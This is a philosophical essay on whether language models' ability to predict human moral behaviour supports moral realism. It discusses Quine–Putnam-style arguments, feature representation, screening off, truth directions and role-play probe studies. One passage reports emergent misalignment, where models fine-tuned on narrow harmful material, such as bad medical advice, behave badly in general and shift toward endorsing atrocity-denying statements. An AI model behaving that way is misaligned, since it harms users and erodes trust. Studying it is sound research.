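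Other research suggests that the effect extends beyond one game but has limits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. *The power of moral words* (2019) describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which players of this game rejected fewer offers when the experimenters called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment", apparently because of moral concerns. But Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) concluded that a preference for efficiency, not for morality, drives cooperation in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays best as long as the other player cooperates too.

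Where the effect does occur, people's choices change because of what seems right to them. Someone who thinks that the rightness of a division depends only on who ends up with what would have to judge it the same under both wordings, and so would predict no change. A realist could reply that the starting amounts make a moral difference. But to predict the players' choices, one would need to know only whether the players thought so.

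### What people think is right and what they do

Even people's views of what is right predict conduct imperfectly. With the second wording, about 77 per cent of the people Capraro and Rand asked thought the equal option was right, but only 47 per cent of players chose it, which cost each of them 2 cents. With the first wording, 94 per cent of players chose the option that most people thought was right, but that option also paid them more.

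A predictor of conduct must allow for the gap between what is right and what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines whether language models allow for it when someone witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the crime (assault, fraud or burglary), its severity and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to family member. For each case, they asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. With variations in wording, this came to 1,296 prompts.

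When the models were asked whether reporting is right, every model's median reporting rate across the combinations of severity and closeness was above 0.9. The rate averaged around 0.5 when they were asked whether people report, and it fell steeply as the offender became closer to the witness. In one case, a witness discovers that a best friend is burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right but that people do not do it, and mentioned loyalty only in explaining the second answer. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were close to their answers about what is right.

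Someone who predicted behavior only from the models' verdicts about rightness would therefore expect people to report a brother nearly as often as a stranger. To predict better, they would need to know about the loyalty that competes with reporting. Many people regard loyalty as a moral concern in its own right, so moral information may still be useful here if it describes the conflicting obligations instead of giving only a single verdict.

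All these figures are outputs of language models, and the gap between them does not measure how often people fail to do what they think is right. The gap also varies between models. In a further test of four versions of the OLMo model, one gave a higher reporting rate for what people do (0.75) than for what is right (0.58).

As a small human check, four annotators considered 80 of the study's cases, and all four agreed in 61 per cent of them. The models' predictions of what people do ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the annotators' answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. But the researchers had asked the annotators whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers are not evidence of how often people report crimes. Two sets of answers can also rank cases in the same order but assign them very different rates. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell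 how accurately the models predict real behavior.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 20 models' predictions with what people did. In one task, the models predicted a player's next choice in an economic game from the game's instructions and the player's choices in earlier rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was off by 17.7 points on average. When the models predicted a player's first choice in one game from the same person's choices in other games, the smallest average error was 24.8 points.

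The models also made people look more alike than they are. Across nine tasks, the predictions of six leading general-purpose models had 53 to 70 per cent of the standard deviation of people's actual responses. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93 per cent but was among the worst at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues gave the models information such as demographics, personality scores and earlier choices, but no ratings of which choices people consider right. Adding ratings like Krupka and Weber's to the game tasks would show how much moral information improves predictions that already draw on a person's past behavior.

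## The argument from prediction to moral facts, premise by premise

Suppose future experiments turn out as well as a moral realist could hope. Ratings of right and wrong greatly improve predictions of what people do, and every network that predicts people well has a component that responds to wrongful acts. The realist could then adapt the Quine–Putnam argument, with a predictor in place of a scientific theory:

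1. The best predictor of what people say and do uses a moral feature that no equally good predictor can do without.
2. That feature represents wrongness.
3. We should believe in whatever our best predictor indispensably represents.
4. So there are facts about wrongness.

The conclusion has to mean that some acts are wrong, since even an error theorist can accept that wrongness is a property while denying that anything has it. Premise 3 must therefore entitle us to believe that some acts have the property the feature represents.

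### Why a good predictor might learn human values

The idea behind premise 1 is older than most of the experiments. In *Alignment By Default*, a blog post on whether AI systems might come to share human values without special effort, Wentworth (2020) imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict all the behavior that their values caused, but we would still not know which part of it corresponded to those values. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to define human values.

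Real networks cannot track every molecule. Wentworth expects them to use "natural abstractions", concepts that summarize the features of a thing that affect what is far away from it. A tree's height might matter to someone across the valley, but the exact position of each of its molecules does not. Networks often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, even when nobody trained them to recognize trees. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

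In later comments, Wentworth was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. Values themselves vary more between cultures than the category of trees does. A reviewer of the post distinguished two meanings of "human values". One is the values an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection, which the reviewer would not recognize even from ten examples. The other is whatever people use the phrase for, which a network can learn from text even if it is as contradictory as the reviewer believes.

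A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* also expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours to some extent in the purely predictive aspects of the natural world. The forum post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that we can now convey to a computer what we mean and prefer, which was impossible ten years earlier. These writers were discussing how to build safe AI, not whether there are moral facts. By "values" they mostly mean what people care about, so their arguments support premise 1 much better than premise 2.

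Premise 1 is unproved. It requires predictive indispensability, the strongest grade of need, which means that every network that predicts people equally well must have a moral feature. Nobody has yet shown even that a network predicts people worse without one. Premises 2 and 3 face difficulties that would remain if premise 1 were true.

### What a feature represents

A feature that becomes active when a story describes a wrongful act need not represent wrongness. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to neural networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a woman sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents either a dog or a horse in poor light, and she was not mistaken about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction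 problem. A related problem concerns distance. The dog causes the brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is not obvious why the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

The feature in the train example has at least five candidates for what it represents:

- The act is wrong.
- The other passengers will condemn it.
- People who write this kind of story condemn such acts.
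- Someone is taking a thing without the owner's consent.
- Something bad is happening.

All five are usually true of stories about theft, so the feature's activity on those stories cannot tell us which of them it represents.

It is easy to choose the wrong candidate. Liga and colleagues traced some seemingly moral features to the word "morally", but other words at the end of the prompt activated them too. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally", "socially" about half as strongly and "logically" about a third as strongly. The features might represent any word that introduces a standard of judgment, but they are very unlikely to represent wrongness.

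A direction that changes a model's moral verdicts can be just as ambiguous. The same researchers computed a direction that separates better from worse versions of phrases about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Adding this direction made all 14 models judge moral phrases more favourably too. It had the same effect on phrases that weren't about anyone's conduct. "Good by some standard" describes the direction better than "morally right" does.

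According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Landau and Keren criticize, networks organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all approximating a single reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar. If networks also came to agree about which acts are morally similar, a realist could suggest that they were approximating moral reality. But Landau and Keren point out that even when two networks share a structure, it can be unclear what the structure represents. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks provide more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's group controlled for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared.

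Many philosophers respond to Fodor's problem by appealing to function. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so a brain state can represent dogs even if horses sometimes cause it. Early versions of the theory derived functions from evolution, which would exclude networks, but Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that requirements of this kind are broadly compatible with representation in AI systems.

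If training gives a feature its function, however, that function is probably not to indicate wrongness. Training rewards a network only for predicting the next word. Suppose the text is a letter from one slave trader to another, and the next word will either praise or condemn a profitable voyage. A network that used a feature tracking whether the voyage was wrong might give praise a probability of 0.1. If the next word were praise, the penalty would be −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. A network that used a feature tracking what slave traders condemn might give praise a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.15 bits. Wherever what is wrong differs from what the writer condemns, training favours the feature that tracks what the writer condemns.

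The realist can reply that children also learn the word "wrong" from other people's praise and blame, yet we don't conclude that they are only talking about what their parents condemn. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks training alone determines what a feature represents. But Landau and Keren, following Shea, emphasize that what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A child who has learned the word can use it to criticize her parents or to decide what to do when nobody is watching, whereas a network that only predicts text uses its feature to predict what people will say.

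### Whether a network is a theory that anyone accepts

Under Quine's criterion, a theory requires the existence of whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true. A trained network is a list of weights, with no sentences or variables, so the criterion does not apply to it. A physicist accepts Coulomb's law as true, but people can rely on a network without accepting it as true, just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing anything about the moon.

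Psychologists have recently had a similar dispute about Centaur, a model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur nevertheless leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behavior without cognition. Another commentary is titled *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

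*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) supports these doubts with an experiment on one decision task. Every language model in the main comparison predicted people's choices better than the standard cognitive model did, and the difference between Centaur and Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model, was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that predictive success is evidence that a model is competent, but not that it works as people do. If predicting people's choices does not show that a network chooses as they do, it is hard to see how it could show that the network's features correspond to moral facts.

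A realist might instead extract a theory from the network, as the Moral Machine researchers used a network to improve a model that people could understand. The result might be a law such as "People usually condemn an act that has property *Z*", where *Z* is whatever the feature responds to. We can accept this law as true, but whether it commits us to moral facts depends on what *Z* is. Accepting it commits us to wrongness if *Z* is wrongness, but not if *Z* is taking things without consent or being the kind of act that people here disapprove of. The network makes the same predictions whichever description we choose, so its success can't be a reason to describe *Z* as wrongness.

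The law might also predict without explaining. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which accurately predicts a protein's structure from its sequence without modelling how the protein folds. Biologists can trust its predictions without believing that anything in a cell corresponds to the steps of its calculation. If we accept Baker's condition that a posit must help to explain something, premise 3 is too permissive as it stands. A follower of Quine might reject the condition, since Quine regarded science as a tool for predicting experience. But Quine's physical objects simplify our account of almost everything we observe, while this argument only requires wrongness to simplify predictions about people.

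### What belief reports commit us to

Any theory of what people condemn will contain many reports of their beliefs. Suppose an anthropologist writes that the people of a remote village think a certain woman is a witch. The anthropologist has not said that there are witches. Writing *W* for "is a witch" and *B* for "the villagers believe that", we can distinguish three claims:

| Claim | In symbols | What it commits the speaker to |
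|---|---|---|
| There is a witch | ∃*x* *W*(*x*) | A witch |
| The villagers believe that there is a witch | *B* ∃*x* *W*(*x*) | Villagers and their beliefs |
| There is someone the villagers believe to be a witch | ∃*x* *B* *W*(*x*) | A person, villagers and their beliefs |

The first claim does not follow from either of the others. In the second, "there is" occurs inside the report and describes how things are according to the villagers, so the anthropologist is not committed to the existence of a witch, or even of a suspect. In the third, "there is" occurs outside the report, so the anthropologist is committed to the existence of a person, but not to that person's being a witch. Likewise, someone who says "The passengers think that she did something wrong" is committed to the existence of the passengers and their moral attitudes, but not to any moral fact.

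A puzzle from the philosopher Peter Geach seems to be a problem for this. One villager thinks that a witch has made his horse ill, and another thinks that she, the same witch, has killed his pig. Neither has any particular woman in mind. The word "she" seems to refer to a witch whom both beliefs are about, so the report seems to require a real witch. But the report could be true because both men had heard the same rumour. To predict what they will do, one would have to keep track of the rumour. Similarly, people might agree that theft is wrong because they share an upbringing, whether or not theft is wrong.

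Reports that use "know" or "see" commit the speaker to the truth of what is known or seen. "They know that she is a witch" is true only if she is one, and "The passengers saw that the theft was wrong" is true only if it was. A realist might therefore prefer a theory of behavior that uses "know" and "see" instead of "think". But a theory that uses "think" seems to predict behavior just as well. Villagers who wrongly think that a woman is a witch will avoid her as carefully as they would if they knew it.

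### Witches, money, manners and rain

Suppose a network must predict whom the villagers will shun. They suspect women of witchcraft for many reasons, including quarrels, dead livestock, old rumours and strange remedies. A network with limited memory might predict far better if it combined these clues into a single feature, and perhaps no network could predict as well without such a feature. A believer in witches could argue that the best predictor needs a witch feature, that this feature represents witches, that we should believe in whatever the best predictor indispensably represents, and therefore that witches exist.

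There are no witches, so one of the premises is false. We have supposed that the network needs the feature. If the feature represents the women villagers take to be witches, then the premise about what it represents is false. If it represents witches, then a predictor can indispensably represent something that does not exist, and the general principle (premise 3 of the moral argument) is false. The moral realist needs to show that wrongness differs from witchcraft in some relevant way, and the network's need for the feature is not such a difference.

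We can construct similar arguments for other things that a predictor of people might need to track:

| Feature | What it helps to predict | Kind of thing | If everyone's attitudes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch | Whom the villagers shun | Unreal | There would still be no witches |
| Money | What shopkeepers accept | Socially constituted | The notes could stop being money |
| Rudeness | When Donald's audience takes offence | Socially constituted, at least in part | His shout could stop being rude |
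| Grammaticality | How English speakers form sentences | Socially constituted | "She goed home" could become correct |
| Rain | Who carries an umbrella | Independent | It would rain as before |

Facts about money, manners and grammar don't depend on what any one person thinks. A shopkeeper can mistake a forged note for a real one, and a child who says "goed" is wrong. But it makes little sense to suppose that all English speakers, past and present, have been wrong about the past tense of "go". Moral realists hold that moral facts are more independent of opinion than this, since they think a whole society can be wrong about slavery.

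Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, in effect treat morality as the same kind of thing as money. They describe values such as fairness as social objects, which a society creates and keeps revising, and a language model as a small-scale version of the society whose texts it learned from. If a model classed helping a friend to spread fake news as unobjectionable, they would not immediately call this a moral error, because it might reveal a system of values that some people really have. On this view, premise 2 is close to the truth, because a feature that captures how people talk about wrongness thereby captures much of what wrongness is. The argument would then establish moral facts, but only ones that depend on what people think. A model would be an incomplete guide even to these social facts because, as Pock and colleagues note, its training text leaves out cultures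 with mainly oral traditions.

A predictor of people might need all five features equally, so we cannot infer what kind of thing a feature corresponds to from the fact that the predictor needs it. We know that rain is independent of us because we see it fill gauges and flood cellars whether or not anyone expects it. We deny that witches exist partly because curses do not harm livestock. Neither conclusion depends on how well we can predict who will carry an umbrella or whom the villagers will shun.

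### Real patterns

The realist's best reply comes from *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991), which is about whether beliefs exist. Dennett thought philosophers were wrong to treat beliefs either as objects in the head, like blood vessels, or as fictions. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

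Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, ten rows of ninety, which form five black bars with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars, which takes very few bits, and then list the flipped dots. If each dot has a chance *q* of being flipped, the most efficient list takes about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits, where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*). That is about 73 bits when *q* is 1 per cent, 422 when it is 10 per cent and 730 when it is 25 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 900, so describing the bars saves nothing and there is no longer a pattern.

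This standard applies directly to predictors. If a predictor gives an event probability *p*, the most efficient code based on its predictions uses about −log₂ *p* bits for that event. Language models are trained to reduce this number. A moral feature that lowers it for people's judgments therefore shortens the description of those judgments. If the reduction is larger than the number of bits needed to describe the feature itself, the feature has captured a real pattern.

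Dennett's other main example, the Game of Life, helps the realist further. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. A group of five cells called a glider can travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who calculates the state of every cell never needs to mention gliders, but someone with less time can predict a great deal by tracking them. Gliders supervene on cells and add nothing for an ideal predictor, yet they are real patterns by Dennett's standard. Wrongness might be similar, and if so, the fact that only limited predictors need it would be no objection to its reality.

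Dennett also maintains that finding a predictive pattern of this sort is finding a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best predictor of this is what passers-by take the sign to mean, not the colour of its letters. The realist could reply to Harman that wrongness has causal power in the same sense, because it predicts condemnation.

But the pattern that explains the crowd is in what passers-by believe. A restaurant with no free lunch could attract just as many people with the same sign until they discovered the deception. Similarly, a network that predicts condemnation compresses data about people's reactions, and the pattern it has certainly found is in those reactions. The witch feature meets Dennett's standard in the same way, since it shortens the description of whom the villagers shun. Dennett contrasts our ordinary psychology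 with astrology, observing that nobody has become rich by betting on astrological patterns. But someone could make money by betting on when believers in astrology will travel, and would need to know their horoscopes to do so.

Dennett's realism is also milder than a moral realist would want. He describes two observers, Jones and Brown, who predict a woman named Ella's behavior from different accounts of her beliefs. Both accounts sometimes fail but predict well over the long run. Dennett holds that both can describe real patterns even though they disagree in important cases, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct. If wrongness were real only in this sense, two networks with different moral features could predict people equally well but classify the same act differently, and nothing would determine whether it was wrong. Most moral realists think at most one of the networks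 could be right.

The realist can still say that the acts have a pattern, as well as the reactions. Many of the acts that people condemn do harm without consent, and this would be true even if nobody condemned them. But the women whom the villagers shun may also have something in common, such as being old, poor and alone, and this does not make them witches. Nobody has a good reason to identify witchcraft with poverty and old age. A naturalist may have good reasons to identify wrongness with harm done without consent, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the network, which could predict the shunning and the condemnation equally well.

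## Whether a predictive feature tracks wrongness or what people judge wrong

When people's moral judgments are correct, we can't tell from a network's accuracy whether one of its features tracks wrongness or only what people judge wrong. A more useful question is whether knowing that an act was wrong would still improve the predictions of someone who already knew how people judged it.

### Screening off

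One variable screens off a second when, once we know the first, the second adds nothing to the prediction. Let *M* mean that an act is wrong, *J* that people judge it wrong and *B* that they protest. On a definition given by the philosopher Papineau, *J* screens off the correlation between *M* and *B* if

P(*M* & *B*) ≠ P(*M*) P(*B*), but P(*M* & *B* | *J*) = P(*M* | *J*) P(*B* | *J*).

In other words, wrongness and protest are correlated, but the correlation disappears among acts that people judge alike.

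Suppose that 500 of 1,000 acts are wrong and that people's judgments match the facts 80 per cent of the time. People protest at 60 per cent of the acts they judge wrong and at 10 per cent of the others:

| | Acts | Protests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, judged wrong | 400 | 240 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, not judged wrong | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Not wrong, judged wrong | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Not wrong, not judged wrong | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

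Protest follows 250 of the 500 wrong acts, a rate of 0.50, and 100 of the other 500, a rate of 0.20. Someone who knew only which acts were wrong could predict protest fairly well. But the rate is 0.6 among acts that people judge wrong and 0.1 among the rest, whether or not the acts are actually wrong. Before learning anything about an act, a predictor has 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether people will protest. Learning whether the act is wrong reduces this to 0.86 bits, and learning how people judge it reduces it to 0.72. Learning both also leaves 0.72, so wrongness adds no information once the predictor knows the judgment.

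The result changes if people protest at 40 of the 100 wrong acts that they don't judge wrong, instead of 10, and the other numbers stay the same. Among acts that nobody judges wrong, the protest rate is then 0.4 for wrong acts and 0.1 for the others, so judgment no longer screens off wrongness. For a predictor who already knows the judgment, learning whether the act is wrong reduces uncertainty by another 0.03 bits per act, on average. A realist who thinks that injustice can cause unrest without anyone judging it unjust should expect a pattern like this.

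Even this pattern would not be enough for the realist. The 100 acts might cause more pain than acts that are neither wrong nor judged wrong, and people might be protesting at the pain. Researchers would have to add measures of pain, loss and fear to the predictor and see whether wrongness still improved its predictions.

The original table also doesn't show that wrongness has no influence. People's beliefs about the weather may screen off rain from umbrella carrying, because rain affects who carries an umbrella only by affecting what people believe. If wrongness led people to judge acts wrong, and these judgments led them to protest, the table would look the same. It would also look the same if an act's non-moral features made it wrong and separately led people to condemn it.

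Theories of causation that use screening off add a condition about time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* describes one on which a cause must make its effect more probable, and no event before or simultaneous with the cause may screen it off. People judge an act after it happens, so their judgments don't disqualify its wrongness as a cause. But the act's non-moral features are present at the same time as its wrongness, and given supervenience, a full description of them does screen it off. This standard may be too strict, since it would also disqualify the water's temperature as a cause in the cracked glass example.

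### Who fills in the table

To use the test, a researcher has to identify wrong acts that nobody judges wrong. She cannot find these acts by surveying the people involved, so she needs a moral theory. Someone who thinks only consequences matter and someone who thinks lying is always wrong would classify a harmless lie differently, and they might reach different conclusions about whether wrongness improves the prediction. If she asks a panel of philosophers to classify the acts instead, her data on wrongness will record the panel's moral attitudes.

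Errors in measuring people's judgments can make wrongness seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the original table is accurate, but a survey records people's judgments correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Among the acts the survey lists as not judged wrong, people will protest at about 25 per cent of those that are wrong and 11 per cent of the rest. The label "wrong" improves the prediction only because it helps identify judgments that the survey recorded incorrectly.

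The figure of 80 per cent was also an assumption. If people's judgments matched the moral facts only half the time, protest would follow 35 per cent of wrong acts and 35 per cent of the others, so wrongness would not help predict protest. If they matched 20 per cent of the time, protest would follow 20 per cent of wrong acts and 50 per cent of the others. In all three cases, people would judge 500 acts wrong and protest at 300 of them. A network trained on descriptions of the acts, the judgments and the protests could therefore have the same data in each case and develop the same feature. Activity in that feature would usually mean that an act was wrong only in the 80 per cent case.

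Any inference from such a feature to wrongness therefore depends on the premise that people's moral judgments match the moral facts much more often than they would by chance.

### When truth helps to predict what people say

People are clearly reliable on many factual subjects, and a network that predicts their words can benefit from distinguishing truth from falsehood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why language models have directions that separate true statements from false ones on many subjects. It suggests that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat, so a network that identifies the first claim as false can better predict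 the second.

They tested the idea in a small artificial world. Each text has a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, such as "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from a list of *K* possible answers. A single hidden bit, *T*, determines which kind of text it is.

Consider a network that has memorized all the correct answers and must predict the second answer. If it ignores *T* and *K* is large, the best it can do is to give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over the list. Its average penalty is then

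*H*₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ *K*,

where *H*₂(ρ) is the uncertainty about *T*, given by the same formula as the cost per dot of listing Dennett's flipped dots.

If the network can infer *T* from the first answer, its penalty is zero on true texts and log₂ *K* bits on the others, which averages (1 − ρ) log₂ *K* bits. Inferring the hidden bit therefore saves *H*₂(ρ) bits. The saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when ρ is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

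Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks that developed a direction separating true texts from false ones, even when it produced only the smallest of these savings. With ρ at 0.99, a network memorized the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of training, but the direction appeared only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the correct second answer a lower probability when the first answer was false. The direction also appeared with ρ at 0.999, but not when every text was true and the direction could not improve the network's predictions.

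The network detects falsehood by comparing the answer in the text with the one it has memorized. When the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a vector (a list of numbers) with a smaller magnitude. A later step rescales every vector to the same magnitude. This amplifies what remains, including the prediction of the second answer, so the network becomes more confident after a true statement.

The researchers acknowledge that the "true" answer in the model is the one that appears most often with that subject in training. This process never compares the text with the world. If nine tenths of the texts had given Lyon as the capital of France, the network would have treated "Lyon" as true. The direction tracks the truth about capitals because most people who write about capitals get them right.

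The researchers also looked for the pattern outside their artificial world. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had labelled events as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.09 per cent had both events labelled as certainly not having happened, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence that falsehoods cluster, since an accurate article can report that several things did not happen. Results from Llama 3 8B, an existing language model, are more direct. After two false sentences, the correct answer to the next sentence was about four and a half times less probable than after two true sentences. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity usually made the correct answer more probable again. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one of several that could produce such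 a direction.

### What a moral truth bit would require

A moral version would replace the subjects with acts and the answers with the verdicts "wrong" and "not wrong". Some speakers would give the correct verdict and others would answer at random. A network that could tell which kind of speaker it was reading would predict the next verdict better.

The saving would be smaller than before, because a random verdict is right half the time. If half the speakers are reliable, knowing whether the current speaker is reliable saves 0.31 bits instead of 1. A network that has seen only one earlier verdict from the speaker saves about 0.07 bits, since a correct verdict may have been luck. The small saving is not a serious obstacle, given how little Ravfogel and colleagues' networks stood to gain.

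More importantly, a network can make such savings without any information about moral truth. Suppose that half the writers in an archive are abolitionists, who condemn both buying slaves and hunting runaways, while the other half defend slavery and condemn neither. Given a writer's first verdict, the network can predict the second with certainty, which saves a full bit. It only needs to infer which camp the writer belongs to. Adding that the abolitionists were right doesn't improve the prediction. If defenders of slavery had written most of the archive, their verdicts would have been the "true" ones in Ravfogel and colleagues' sense.

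People who correctly name the capital of France all give the same answer, whereas people who get it wrong may give many different ones, so someone who didn't know the answer could guess it from the pattern of agreement. In the archive, by contrast, the members of each camp agree with one another. A realist would have better evidence if people agreed when their moral judgments were correct and gave varied answers when they were mistaken. But even then, people might agree because they had similar upbringings or interests.

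A moral truth bit therefore requires that there are moral facts, that some speakers match them more reliably than others, and that no non-moral fact about the speakers, such as their camp, predicts their verdicts equally well. The second requirement again relies on the reliability premise, which many opponents of realism deny.

Schechter includes a version of this premise in a strong form of non-naturalist realism, which holds that the moral claims we believe after reflection and discussion are mostly true, or at least that we do significantly better than chance. He argues that such success would be striking and would need an explanation. These realists cannot explain it by saying that our beliefs determine the fundamental moral facts. They also cannot easily say that the facts cause our beliefs, because they deny that moral facts are natural.

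Sharon Street adds that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a striking coincidence if those beliefs also matched independent moral truths. Schechter thinks the challenge does not depend on evolution. He argues that realists would lack an explanation of why our moral beliefs are reliable even if we knew nothing about natural selection, and that if they had one, the evolutionary story would not be worrying.

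Naturalists have a simpler answer, since natural facts can cause beliefs. For non-naturalists, Schechter thinks the most plausible direct reply is that some third factor explains both the moral facts and our beliefs about them. In a simple version due to Enoch, selection led our ancestors to believe that it is good to act in ways that promote survival. Survival usually is good, so many of their beliefs were true. One can still ask why what selection favours should also be good. Schechter also points out that our beliefs about logic and mathematics face a similar challenge, and few people would give up realism about all of them. But he concludes that nobody has shown that the challenge can be met.

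A realist who replies in this way assumes that survival is good. Schechter considers this legitimate because the challenge is to explain our reliability, not to provide new evidence for moral realism. But the argument from neural networks is supposed to give us a reason to believe in moral facts, so it cannot start by assuming that some things are good and that people reliably judge which ones are.

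### Characters with outdated beliefs

If a network has a direction for truth, that direction might simply follow whoever is speaking. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having language models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical members of past societies. (Benjamin Sturgeon is not the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who replied to Harman.) For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

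The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then compared several ways of making Llama 3.3 70B take on a character. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in the voice of a character such as Darwin, the model identified itself as that character 98 per cent of the time. But the fine-tuning raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended such a belief 14 per cent of the time when someone challenged it.

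A more thorough method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. This raised the readings by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also looked for a direction separating the false statements a character would accept from those the character would reject, and found one almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model evidently represents what a character would say separately from whatever the truth probe measures.

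It is less certain what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues note that it may respond to how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. After the first kind of fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43, nearly halfway from false to true, although training had raised that average only slightly. Statements about the aether may get intermediate readings because many books discuss it seriously.

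A comparison closer to morality used models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The readings changed most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people responsible for them. In the Llama model, the readings for these statements moved 0.28 of the way from false to true. Classing such an endorsement as false is partly a moral judgment, so the readings on some morally charged statements evidently depend on training unrelated to the moral facts about those cases.

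A moral version of the experiment would train a probe on moral claims that most people now accept or reject, then have the model play an ancient slave owner. If the model said that slavery was permissible but the probe's reading for that claim hardly changed, the moral feature would not represent what the current speaker judges. It could still represent what most people today judge, or what most people who wrote the training text judged. The moral labels would come from present opinion, whereas physicists have evidence against the aether other than people's opinions about it. To separate present opinion from moral fact, researchers would need moral claims that most people now get wrong, and they could not label those claims without taking a moral position themselves.

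Researchers could also train a new network only on writing from a society that accepted slavery. If the network's moral feature grouped slavery with theft and assault, its classification of slavery would differ from the writers' view. A realist might find this encouraging, but the network might only have generalized the writers' disapproval of force and theft to a case they had exempted. The result would then be a discovery about what their attitudes implied.

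### What Anna thinks and what is so

Networks can also keep one person's mistaken belief apart from the facts of a story. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave language models stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

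The researchers located two parts of this process by copying small portions of a model's activity from one story to another. One portion holds the colour, and copying it from a story with a different colour changed the answer to that colour. In three models, directions found using questions about Anna's belief worked 87 to 95 per cent as well on questions about the cup. So this part of the activity doesn't determine whether the colour is the one Anna believes or the actual one.

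Other directions, active at the end of the question, select which of the two colours the model retrieves, with one set for belief and another for reality. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief set reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to none, and deleting the reality set reduced correct answers about the cup from 100 to 2 per cent. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. Under the grades of need set out earlier, these directions are necessary to the network, at least for these stories. Steele and colleagues caution that the stories follow a few simple templates and that they examined the mechanism only in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

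"Reality" in these experiments is whatever the story states apart from Anna's belief. If a story stated that the cup was really haunted, the correct answer would be "haunted". So the reality directions help a network follow a story, but provide no evidence about what exists outside the story.

The closest moral version would use a story in which Anna thinks that taking the purse was fine, but it was actually wrong. Researchers could delete the reality directions they had found with coloured cups and test whether the model could still classify the act as wrong. If it couldn't, it would be processing moral statements in the same way as statements about cups. This would be some evidence that people write about morality as something one can be mistaken about, which error theorists already accept.

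A more interesting test would leave out the narrator's verdict. Suppose Anna knows that the woman is taking a stranger's purse and still thinks it is fine. The story contains no correct verdict for the model to retrieve. If the model completes "In fact, taking the purse was" with "wrong", the verdict has to come from what it learned in training. This would show that the model has learned a default moral verdict that can differ from a character's. That verdict might be correct, or it might be the most common one in the training text.

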